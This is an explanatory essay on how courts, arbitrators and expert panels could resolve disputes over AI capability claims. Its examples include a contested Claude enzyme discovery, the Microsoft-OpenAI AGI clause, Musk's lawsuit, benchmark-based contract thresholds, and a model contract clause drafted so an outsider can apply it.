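# Settling disputes over what an AI system can do: courts, arbitration and expert panels

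## What these disputes are about and who can settle them

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot or soon will be able to do a specified task under specified conditions. Companies write such claims into contracts and sales material, investors sue over them, and regulators impose duties based on them. When the parties disagree and something valuable depends on the answer, a judge, a jury, a private arbitrator or a technical specialist has to decide. Most judges and jurors have never tested an AI system, but courts have long handled disputes about drugs, machines and companies that judges and jurors understood no better at first.

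### A disputed discovery

A disagreement in the press in the autumn of 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties these disputes raise. On September 23, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system of enzymes in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

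About 950 Claude agents (copies of the model that each work through a job with software tools) spent 21 hours on a database of genetic sequences. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). In one of these systems, a long row of evenly spaced repeats sat beside the enzyme's gene. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system is for. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), adds that the repeats show up as separate pieces of RNA when a virus of this type infects *Staphylococcus*.

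Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected within days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects the exchange. Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes, which it nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year, but had published nothing. The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, as quoted by Recul. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists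 cannot see them.

"The AI did it" turns out to contain at least three questions here, and each needs different evidence.

The agents noticed a pattern around an enzyme that earlier studies had identified. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes with working out what the system does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the post and the magazine's own view that narrowing 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. Harrington and Anthropic could agree on everything that happened in those 21 hours and still disagree about whether to call it a discovery.

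Anthropic's own descriptions of how independently Claude worked vary. Its announcement limits the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credited the find "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. The technical report describes a search that ran "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These could all be true of different stages of the work. Yoon and colleagues also report that the session transcripts show Claude recognizing the repeats by reading the DNA directly. This is decent evidence of independence in the search phase, and better than anything Mestre has offered to the contrary. But independence after the prompt means little unless we know how much the prompt gave away. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul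 quotes, called such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The dispute is also about how new the finding was. Anthropic's reply concerns published work and Mestre's complaint concerns unpublished work, so both may be right. Outsiders cannot yet compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." His comment suggests the finding was not new in the everyday sense, but it leaves open whether anyone had written it down.

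No money depended on any of this. If a contract had promised $50 million for "a new biological discovery made autonomously by an AI system", someone would have had to rule on all three.

### Models, benchmarks and elicitation

A model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers, often billions of them, that a developer sets by training the program on large amounts of data. Nobody writes its abilities in line by line, so even the developer has to test it to learn what it can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The name "Claude" covers a family of models that differ in ability and succeed one another within months, so a capability claim about "Claude" is ambiguous unless it gives the version. The technical report on the enzymes, for example, traces the recognition of the repeats to signals inside one member of the family,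 Mythos 5.

The usual way to compare models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark results are comparable only to the extent that they were produced under similar conditions. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, achieved a 40% hit rate designing proteins to bind a target called RBX1, against 3.7% for the human entrants in an earlier competition. The scoring rule, whether the protein binds, is unusually clear for biology, but the two tests were separate and the model worked in what the company calls single-target mode. A lawyer for the losing side would ask how many designs each could submit, with what tools and at what cost, before accepting that the two percentages measure the same thing.

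Those questions are about elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. These can change the results greatly. Anthropic describes a team that asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve sequence data from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use for surveillance and for developing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the team added gget virus, a retrieval tool that fetches records by fixed rules, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. If a contract names the model but not the tools, the parties can disagree in good faith about whether the model can do the job.

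### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about whether a system has reached a threshold. The best-known example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Some companies have made contract rights depend on it, but it has no agreed test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) works through a stylized AGI claim and concludes that it is "not publicly adjudicable as stated". The paper specifies that one coherent definition would prove it wrong, if that definition fixed the verdict without pairing a permissive choice of what to measure with a demanding choice of comparison group. The difficulty is more in the wording of the claim than in the system. A threshold such as "at least 99% of records correct on this dataset, using these tools" would be much easier to apply.

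Other disputes are about whether a system does what its seller said it would. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw instrument files and a two-sentence prompt. The model returned finished chemical analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and put a compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. If a chemicals firm subscribed because of this demonstration and got poor results from its own files, Anthropic's statement about the demonstration would still be accurate. The dispute would be over whether the statement amounted to a promise about other people's files. A couple of successes are weak evidence of how often the model would fail across a thousand attempts.

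A forecast dispute is about whether a system is likely to do something it does not do yet. Amodei has said that Claude may one day run laboratory equipment itself, "but we aren't doing that today", as Bot Mutiny reports. An insurer writing a three-year policy for the lab, or a regulator setting its safety conditions, would have to judge now how soon that might happen. Testing the current model helps only a little, so the evidence is mostly past trends and expert opinion. If the matter later comes to court, the judge will often have to ask whether the forecast was reasonable when it was made, regardless of whether it came true.

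The hardest disputes are counterfactual ones, about whether the system would have done something if a party had tried. In the virus database example, suppose a large company has bought the start-up behind one of the agents and owes the founders a further payment if accuracy reaches 99% within two years. The buyer never adds a retrieval tool, and accuracy stays low. The founders say that any serious effort would have reached 99%. An engineer can test part of this claim by adding the tool to the same version of the model and counting the errors, but no experiment can show what the buyer's staff would have tried, in what order and with what budget. Mestre's objection also raises a counterfactual, about whether the agents would have flagged the repeats if people with less knowledge of the field had written the prompt. Anthropic could rerun the search with a less detailed prompt on the same version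 of the model, which would take 21 hours of computing and much less effort than a lawsuit.

### Facts, law and proof

A finding of fact settles what happened or what is true of the world, while a ruling of law settles what a rule or contract requires. An expert can help establish what the enzyme prompt contained, which is a question of fact. But whether a search that began with a detailed prompt counts as "autonomous" under a particular clause depends on what the clause means, and a biologist or computer scientist has no special authority on that. US judges generally treat the meaning of clear contract language as a question of law, but when the language is ambiguous they may take evidence of what the parties intended, and its meaning becomes partly a question of fact. AI contracts that use words like "autonomous", "AGI" or "human-level" without defining them are likely to be treated as ambiguous,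 since hardly anyone agrees on what these words mean.

One side also carries the burden of proof, the duty to prove a point, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how sure the decider must be. Most civil cases require only that a point be more likely than not. For some issues, US courts require clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard that a company must meet to challenge the validity of an issued patent. So a judge who thinks it 60% likely that the Claude agents worked without meaningful help would find for the claimant under the ordinary standard but against the claimant under the stricter one.

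A capability claim with several parts can succeed in court even when the claim as a whole is more likely false than true. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. It arises because courts usually ask whether the claimant has proved each element separately. Under the $50 million clause, for example, a judge might put a 70% probability on each of three elements: that there was a discovery, that the AI made it autonomously, and that it was new. The claimant would win on that approach, but if the elements are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

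Scientists can leave a question open without losing the respect of their peers. The technical report on the enzymes states that its authors "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active" and that the system's role is "currently unknown". A court with a payment in dispute has to decide, because declining to order the payment is a win for the party that did not want to pay. If the evidence does not settle the question, the court rules against the party that had the burden of proof. A company that loses a case about its model may therefore have lost because it could not prove the capability, not because the court found that the model lacks it, and newspapers will not always report the difference.

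Who bears the burden of proof matters more when one side holds the evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, argue that AI cases with merit often end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. They attribute the imbalance to unequal access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. In the enzyme dispute, each side holds some of the evidence, since the agents' transcripts are at Anthropic and the draft dissertation is in Mestre's private account.

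### Who decides

A court hears evidence from both sides, applies the law and issues a judgment that the state will enforce, even against people who never agreed to take part. Courts have so far examined few AI capabilities closely. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that the cases mostly involved companies litigating over intellectual property and consumer protection under statutes older than the technology. It also found that claims often ended on preliminary points, such as whether the claimant had standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue) or had agreed to arbitrate.

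In the United States a jury of ordinary citizens decides the disputed facts in many civil suits for damages, and the judge instructs them on the law. Jurors usually give a verdict without reasons, so nobody can check how they understood a benchmark. Most other countries leave civil cases to judges.

Arbitration is a private hearing before arbitrators whom the parties choose, often under a contract clause they signed years earlier. The arbitrators can be engineers as well as lawyers. Their decision, called an award, is binding, and courts rarely reopen it.

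Expert determination is narrower. The parties agree in their contract that a specialist will decide one defined technical question, usually without a trial, as an accountant might settle the closing balance sheet after the sale of a company. It would work well for deciding whether version 4 of a system scored above 90% on a particular benchmark, but not whether the seller misled the buyer.

A judge can also appoint a neutral expert to investigate and report, while the judge or jury still decides the dispute. US federal judges have this power but seldom use it. They mostly rely on experts the parties hire.

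None of these bodies has handled many disputes about frontier models, so the useful evidence comes from older cases in which non-specialists had to rule on technical facts with large sums at stake. A material adverse change clause lets a buyer or lender withdraw if a business suffers a serious, lasting decline. In 2018 a Delaware judge had to decide whether problems at the drug maker Akorn, including unreliable laboratory data, freed the German company Fresenius from a $4.3 billion purchase. An earnout is the part of a purchase price that the buyer pays only if the business or product later reaches agreed milestones. In one earnout case, with more than $1 billion at stake, a judge had to work out how a surgical robot would have fared if Johnson & Johnson had backed it as agreed. The enablement rule requires a patent to teach a skilled person to make and use the whole claimed invention without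 undue experimentation. The US Supreme Court applied it in 2023 to Amgen's claim over a broad class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies. The judges in these cases published their reasons, so later parties can see which evidence persuaded them. The comparison is weakest on speed, because a drug factory or a patent document stays much the same during a case, while a developer may have replaced the disputed model before the first hearing.

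## Writing a capability condition an outsider can apply

The best-known capability condition in any contract comes from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on OpenAI not yet having built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies rewrote the condition at least twice and then stopped tying payments to it. There is no public record of anyone applying it.

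### The Microsoft and OpenAI AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", a phrase Willison (2026) found while tracing the AGI clause through OpenAI's old web pages for *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The license therefore had to define where AGI begins. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 36-page contract stayed private until it became a trial exhibit in 2026. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract's definition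 is almost identical to the Charter's, but uses "a highly autonomous system" instead of "highly autonomous systems".

Even the words "a system" could be disputed. If OpenAI had built fifty specialized models that together outperformed people at most paid work, though none did so alone, Microsoft would have argued that they were not "a system", and OpenAI would have answered that fifty models behind one website are. The rest of the definition is even harder to apply. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. "Outperform" could mean doing a job better or doing it more cheaply, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which grades AGI definitions on how well an outsider could apply them, gives the Charter's wording the middle mark on all five of its criteria. It finds that the wording leaves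 several boundaries unsettled, including occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time.

The companies later added a profit requirement. In December 2024 the news site The Information described an undisclosed 2023 agreement, in a passage that Willison quotes. Under that agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this requirement was in addition to the capability definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and expected no annual profit until 2029, so if only actual profits counted, the contract's definition of AGI would not be met for years, whatever the models could do. But the reported wording was "the ability to generate" profits, which a system could have before it earned any, so somebody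 would have had to decide whether a profit forecast was good enough.

Before October 2025, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, OpenAI alone was apparently to decide when it had achieved AGI, even though declaring that it had would have reduced Microsoft's rights.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) that it would still declare AGI itself, but that an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to host the interface through which other firms' software uses the models, would last until AGI. Its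 rights to models and products, including any built after AGI, would run to a fixed date, the end of 2032.

Little else about the panel is public. The companies did not disclose its members or how they would choose them. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* adds that they gave no criteria and no clear definition of AGI. They also did not say how sure the panel had to be, how long it could take, whether it could inspect unreleased models or what would happen if its members disagreed. The published terms give Microsoft no way to start the process, although Microsoft had little reason to want one. The trial exhibit shows the definition the parties signed in 2019, which may or may not be the one the panel would have used. OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (February 27, 2026) says that the definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, without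 stating either.

Two months later they changed the terms again. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, however far its technology advances, but the payments now have an overall cap, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026). Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are probably right about the payments, but the April announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods, so part of the clause may survive in the private text. No public record shows that the panel has met or decided anything.

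*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cautions that no public evidence shows the parties found the trigger unworkable. The companies did credit the new terms with "greater predictability", which is consistent with their having found it unworkable. An outsider with the payment records can apply a date and a cap without knowing anything about AI.

### Asking a court whether GPT-4 is AGI

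A judge nearly had to interpret the same words after Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company at the end of February 2024. He asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Such a ruling would have put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, outside Microsoft's license.

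Musk's evidence that GPT-4 met the definition was weak. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. Those scores show that the model was good at exams, but lawyers are not paid to take exams. The complaint also cited a paper by Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. OpenAI's lawyers could easily reply that the paper itself called the model incomplete. Musk had a better argument about who should decide whether the company had reached AGI. He alleged that OpenAI's board lacked "substantial AI expertise" and could not judge the question independently.

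Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court two months later. By the time it came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the main question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by becoming a commercial company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case" in the way a patent dispute is, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* (2026). She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail. On April 30 Musk acknowledged under questioning that no contract had set the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

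On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Nobody ruled on whether GPT-4, by then three years old, was AGI.

Courts normally decide only what they must, so a judge who can decide a case on a time limit has no reason to define "economically valuable work" as well. Companies sometimes sign a vague term because neither side will accept the other's version, and they assume a court will define it if they ever need it to. Musk's lawsuits lasted more than two years without producing a definition.

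### Amazon's hidden milestone

In February 2026, on the day Microsoft and OpenAI reaffirmed their AGI definition, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The first $15 billion was due by the end of March. The other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met", according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (2026).

GeekWire found those conditions in the securities filings. Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but OpenAI's initial public offering or a "Mandatory Funding Event" can force it to. Amazon has five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event. The companies blacked out the definition of that event, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns a capability, a sales figure or something else.

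The Verge and others speculated that the hidden milestone was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this to mean that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause, which may well be true. But read literally, Altman ruled out only new deals that stop at AGI, and reaching the Amazon milestone would trigger a payment.

The visible terms are more useful to a drafter. The obligation expires on December 31, 2028, if neither event has happened and Amazon has not already invested the full amount. Either company can ask a court to order the other to perform, and damages cannot exceed the unpaid part of the commitment. Both gave up the right to a jury, so a judge would decide whether an event had occurred. But the $35 billion commitment also ends if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ends, and they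 have not published that agreement. A party that wanted to avoid paying might find it easier to end the collaboration than to dispute the milestone.

### Why one system gets several verdicts

If the parties do write "AGI" into a contract, the outcome depends heavily on which definition the decider picks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, sorts the main definitions by what they count and compares the results of applying them to the AI systems that researchers tested in 2024 and 2025. The table draws on that comparison.

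| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the systems of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Popular claims that AI already beats most people | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human labor | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that AI is replacing workers widely |
| Position on a scale of ability and breadth | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | "Emerging", one level below "Competent" |
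| Match with the full range of human mental abilities | A test battery based on human psychology | Not AGI: strong on knowledge, very weak at storing long-term memories |
| Speed of learning unfamiliar tasks | François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Not AGI: the best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of the private set |

Two of these definitions can use the same standard of comparison and still give opposite answers, even when both sides accept every test result. A claim that AI outperforms "a well-educated adult" may rest on a list of tasks where it does. The psychological battery also compares the system with a well-educated adult, but it requires a match in every main ability, so a system with one serious weakness fails.

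Aguilera Briones chose the definitions for the comparison, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that no independent evaluators have tried to reproduce the results. The evidence is also old for this field, and some verdicts could well be different for the models of late 2026. But the basic problem does not depend on the scoring. Freethink lists three working definitions from surveys of AI experts, which require a system to beat human workers at every task, to beat the median person at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, or to match a typical person at 99% of paid tasks. A system that beats the median worker at 93% of paid tasks and does worse at the rest would pass the 90% test and fail the other two.

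A contract can remove much of the uncertainty by choosing one definition. But some of the better-specified definitions measure things a buyer may not care about. For example, proof that software quickly learns to solve visual puzzles is of little use to a company that wants it to process insurance claims.

### Benchmark scores

An outsider can apply a condition based on a benchmark score by comparing two numbers, but it is hard to choose a score that will still indicate the relevant capability when the condition comes due.

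FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Suppose that in autumn 2025 a buyer had relied on a forecast like Todd's and promised a start-up's founders a bonus for reaching 50%, intending to reward a breakthrough several years off. The start-up could have reached that score in about a year through progress the whole industry was making, so the clause would have been a bad bargain for the buyer even though a court could easily have applied it.

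Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same group's median for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low. Forecasts are probably reliable enough to set a threshold for next year, but a threshold for three years ahead is mostly a guess. Todd attributes some of the error to treating every point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. Progress has followed a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a threshold that looks remote may be only a few doublings away.

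Some conditions become impossible to meet, rather than easy, as models improve. If a clause requires a model to beat its best competitor by ten percentage points and the competitor scores 94%, the model would need 104%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them.

Published scores also change. Epoch AI first reported the best end-of-2025 score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. If a contract had required a company to pay once the score reached 70%, only the corrected figure would have triggered the payment. Benchmark designers can change the test too. Aguilera Briones notes that scores on the first and second versions of ARC-AGI are not directly comparable, so a clause that names only "ARC-AGI" leaves the parties to argue over which version they meant.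 A contract should name the version of the benchmark, the source of the score and a date after which corrections no longer count.

### Money as a stand-in

If the condition is a sum of money, the parties can hand the question to accountants, who have more settled rules than AI researchers do, but those rules still leave choices. In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. A month later Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference came from how sales through partners were counted. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's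 method so investors could compare the two companies.

Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Which one fits depends partly on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. A payment due at $60 billion of "annualized revenue" would therefore have been owed under one acceptable method and not under the other. The word "annualized" is also a problem because it means projecting a shorter period's sales over a whole year. A seller with one exceptional month could pass the threshold and end the year well short of it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned in September that the two companies' headline figures were not directly comparable.

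A drafter can fix most of this by attaching a worked example and requiring audited revenue for a full financial year. But revenue and profit are still poor measures of capability. A mediocre model can sell well because it comes free with office software that companies already use, and an excellent one can lose money because it costs too much to run. OpenAI's models improved enormously in years when the company made no profit. Revenue is the right condition if an investor only wants a share of commercial success, but calling that condition AGI is needlessly confusing.

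### Leaving it to a third party

The parties can also agree to accept a third party's verdict. This works well when the third party already makes that judgment for other reasons, as when a payment depends on a regulator's approval of a drug. No regulator certifies AGI, so Microsoft and OpenAI had to create their own panel.

A panel cannot fix a definition that its members read differently. If three experts receive the Charter's wording and no instructions, one may count occupations, another may count wages, and the third may refuse to answer before seeing labor market evidence. The result then depends largely on who is chosen for the panel, as both sides know. It may be hard to find candidates who have not worked for a frontier AI company, invested in one, or publicly predicted when AGI will arrive.

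The contract should let either side call for a decision. Under the October 2025 terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration. That suited a clause in which OpenAI would gain if the panel confirmed the declaration. But if the only party that can start the process would lose money by doing so, the panel may never meet. The contract should also name someone to fill empty seats if one side refuses to appoint anybody, and state whether the members act as arbitrators or as experts, because courts treat the two kinds of decision differently.

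### A vague clause, rewritten

Suppose an investor and an AI company have agreed on this:

> The Investor will pay the Company a further $50 million once the Company's AI performs at the level of an experienced software engineer.

An outsider cannot apply this clause because it does not identify the AI, the engineer or the work, and it never expires. A version an outsider could apply might read as follows.

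1. The Tester will draw 300 tasks from private software projects that neither party has seen. Each task must have taken a professional engineer between 4 and 16 hours. Before any test, the Tester will write pass-or-fail checks for every task and keep both tasks and checks secret.
2. The Company will name one version of its model and deposit a copy with the Tester. The Company may not change that version during a test.
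3. The model gets one attempt at each task, with the tools listed in the schedule, up to 24 hours and up to $200 of computing at the Company's public prices on the day. The Company writes the prompts and may practice on 50 other tasks. Nobody may help the model once an attempt has begun.
4. The Investor must pay if the model passes at least 240 of the 300 tasks in a test that starts on or before June 30, 2028. The Company may take the test twice, with new tasks each time.
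5. The Tester is [a named organization]. If it cannot act, [a named institution] will appoint a replacement that has had no financial ties to either party for three years. The Tester's count is final unless it results from fraud or an obvious error in arithmetic. An arbitrator will decide any dispute about what these terms mean.
6. If the tasks leak or a listed tool disappears, the Tester will draw a new set by the same method. The Tester will run [a named, freely downloadable model] on both sets and move the pass mark by the difference between its two scores. If the Tester cannot do this within 90 days, the Investor will pay $15 million and owe nothing more. A party that caused the problem cannot benefit from this term.

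The limit of two tests makes it less likely that a model passes by luck. A model that would pass 77% of all such tasks in the long run would pass 231 of 300 randomly drawn tasks on average, but it would reach 240 about 12% of the time. Its chance of reaching 240 at least once would be about 40% with four tries on new tasks, and about 23% with two. Bad luck can also hurt the Company, since a model with a true rate of 83% would fall short on about 7% of single tests. Using more tasks would reduce both errors but cost more.

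The third term fixes elicitation, which can decide the result by itself, as the retrieval tool did in Anthropic's virus database example. The spending limit stops the Company from passing by running thousands of copies on each task at a price no customer would pay. Computing for a full test would cost at most $60,000, which is little compared with a $50 million payment. Writing 300 reliable checks would probably cost more than the computing.

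Under the adjustment in the last term, if the downloadable model passes 150 of the old tasks and 135 of the new ones, the pass mark falls from 240 to 225. This is approximate, because tasks that are harder for a weak model may be no harder for a strong one. The $15 million matters more, since it gives each side something to lose from a deadlock. The parties should set it near what they think the condition is worth when they sign. If the sum is too high, a Company that expects to fail will hope for a deadlock, and if it is too low, the Investor will.

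The new clause no longer mentions an experienced software engineer. Engineers also work out what a customer needs, argue about priorities and maintain code for years, and none of the 300 tasks tests those skills. A model could trigger the $50 million payment and still be a poor replacement for anyone on the Investor's staff. The Investor has to decide before signing whether the tasks are close enough to the work it wants done, because the Tester will only count how many the model passes.

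## Choosing between a court, an arbitrator and an expert panel

The rewritten clause only requires the Tester to run 300 tasks and count the passes. If the Investor accuses the Company of helping the model during the test, or the two disagree about whether a patched model is still "one version", counting passes won't settle the dispute, so someone else has to decide it. Courts, arbitrators and expert panels differ in what they may decide, what evidence they can get and whether anyone can correct their mistakes.

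The table compares the options under US practice. A standing technical committee is a group of specialists who serve for years, usually to help a court supervise a company. Its column is based on the committee in the US government's case against Google over internet search.

| | Judge | Jury | Arbitrators | Contract expert | Standing committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | The court | Random draw, minus people the judge or lawyers remove | The parties, or an institution if they cannot agree | The parties | The parties nominate, the judge appoints |
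| Power to compel evidence | Strong, even against outsiders | None; jurors hear what the judge admits | Good against the parties, limited against outsiders | Only what the contract gives | What the judgment gives |
| Secrecy | Mostly public, with sealed trade secrets | Public trial, private deliberation | Private, if the contract or rules require it | Private, if the contract requires it | Private work, but disputes reach public court files |
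| Speed | Months if urgent, otherwise years | Usually years | Often a year or more | 30 to 45 days on paper | About a year to set up |
| Reasons | Usually a written opinion | Usually none | Usually, if the parties want them | As the contract requires | Advice and reports |
| Appeal | Yes, but facts only for clear error | Yes, but the facts usually stand | Almost none on facts | Almost none on facts; in Delaware, a fresh look at law | The company can object to the judge |

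A judge can order outsiders to hand over evidence, which matters if a cloud provider holds the logs. But a developer with an unreleased model may care more about keeping it out of the press than about winning, and will usually prefer a private process.

### Expert or arbitrator

A contract could appoint a computer scientist as either an expert or an arbitrator. As an arbitrator, she could interpret the contract, decide who broke it and order somebody to pay, all of which an expert normally leaves to a court. Many US merger agreements choose Delaware law, so Delaware judges have often had to decide which role a contract creates when its wording is unclear.

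Delaware courts distinguish arbitration from expert determination with a test from a New York City Bar report, which Justice Traynor (2023) adopted for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*. The result depends on how much authority the parties gave the decider. If each side has a right to present its case, and the decider can rule on law as well as fact and award damages, the process is probably arbitration. If the process is informal and covers one factual question within the decider's specialty, it is probably expert determination.

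The difference between an expert and an arbitrator mattered in a dispute over $40 million of tax deductions between the publisher Informa, which bought Penton in 2016 for about $1.56 billion, and Penton's former owner. Under the buyer's treatment of the deductions, it owed the seller about $600,000. Under the seller's, it owed roughly $16 million. Their contract sent such disputes to Ernst & Young, acting "as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". Each side could make one presentation and one written reply, with no witnesses or exchange of evidence, and the accountants had 45 days to give a written decision with reasons. The seller wanted to show them early drafts of the deal. An arbitrator could have decided whether to consider the drafts. Because Ernst & Young was only an expert, Vice Chancellor Laster (2018), in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, interpreted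 the contract himself and ruled the drafts out. This took more than seven months, and the accountants' 45 days had not started when he ruled.

Laster relied partly on *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse*, which the Delaware Supreme Court had decided a year earlier. Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business and wanted an independent auditor to rule that the seller's past accounts broke US accounting rules. The auditor had 30 days, could read only the parties' written submissions and had to answer in a "brief written statement". The court held that an auditor working under those limits could settle a few narrow disputes but could not decide whether the past accounts followed the rules. By the same reasoning, a tester with 30 days to score a model under an agreed test protocol (the written plan of what is measured and how) could not rule that the protocol was unsound.

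Terrell's case concerned the meaning of the contract. Jason Terrell, a former director of a drug company, said that a later grant of stock options had not cancelled his earlier ones. The contract sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of the company's own directors, whose answer would be "final and binding". The committee ruled for the company without giving reasons, and the lower court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court agreed that the committee was closer to an expert than an arbitrator, so it sent the case back. An expert's finding of fact within her specialty stands unless there was fraud or bad faith, but Delaware judges decide questions of law afresh.

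This is a serious problem for a panel asked to apply a vague capability condition. Whether a model passed 240 tasks is a question of fact, but a panel deciding whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" must first decide what those words mean. A Delaware court would owe the panel's reading no deference unless the parties had set up a real arbitration. The companies never said publicly whether the 2025 AGI panel would have acted as an arbitrator or as an expert.

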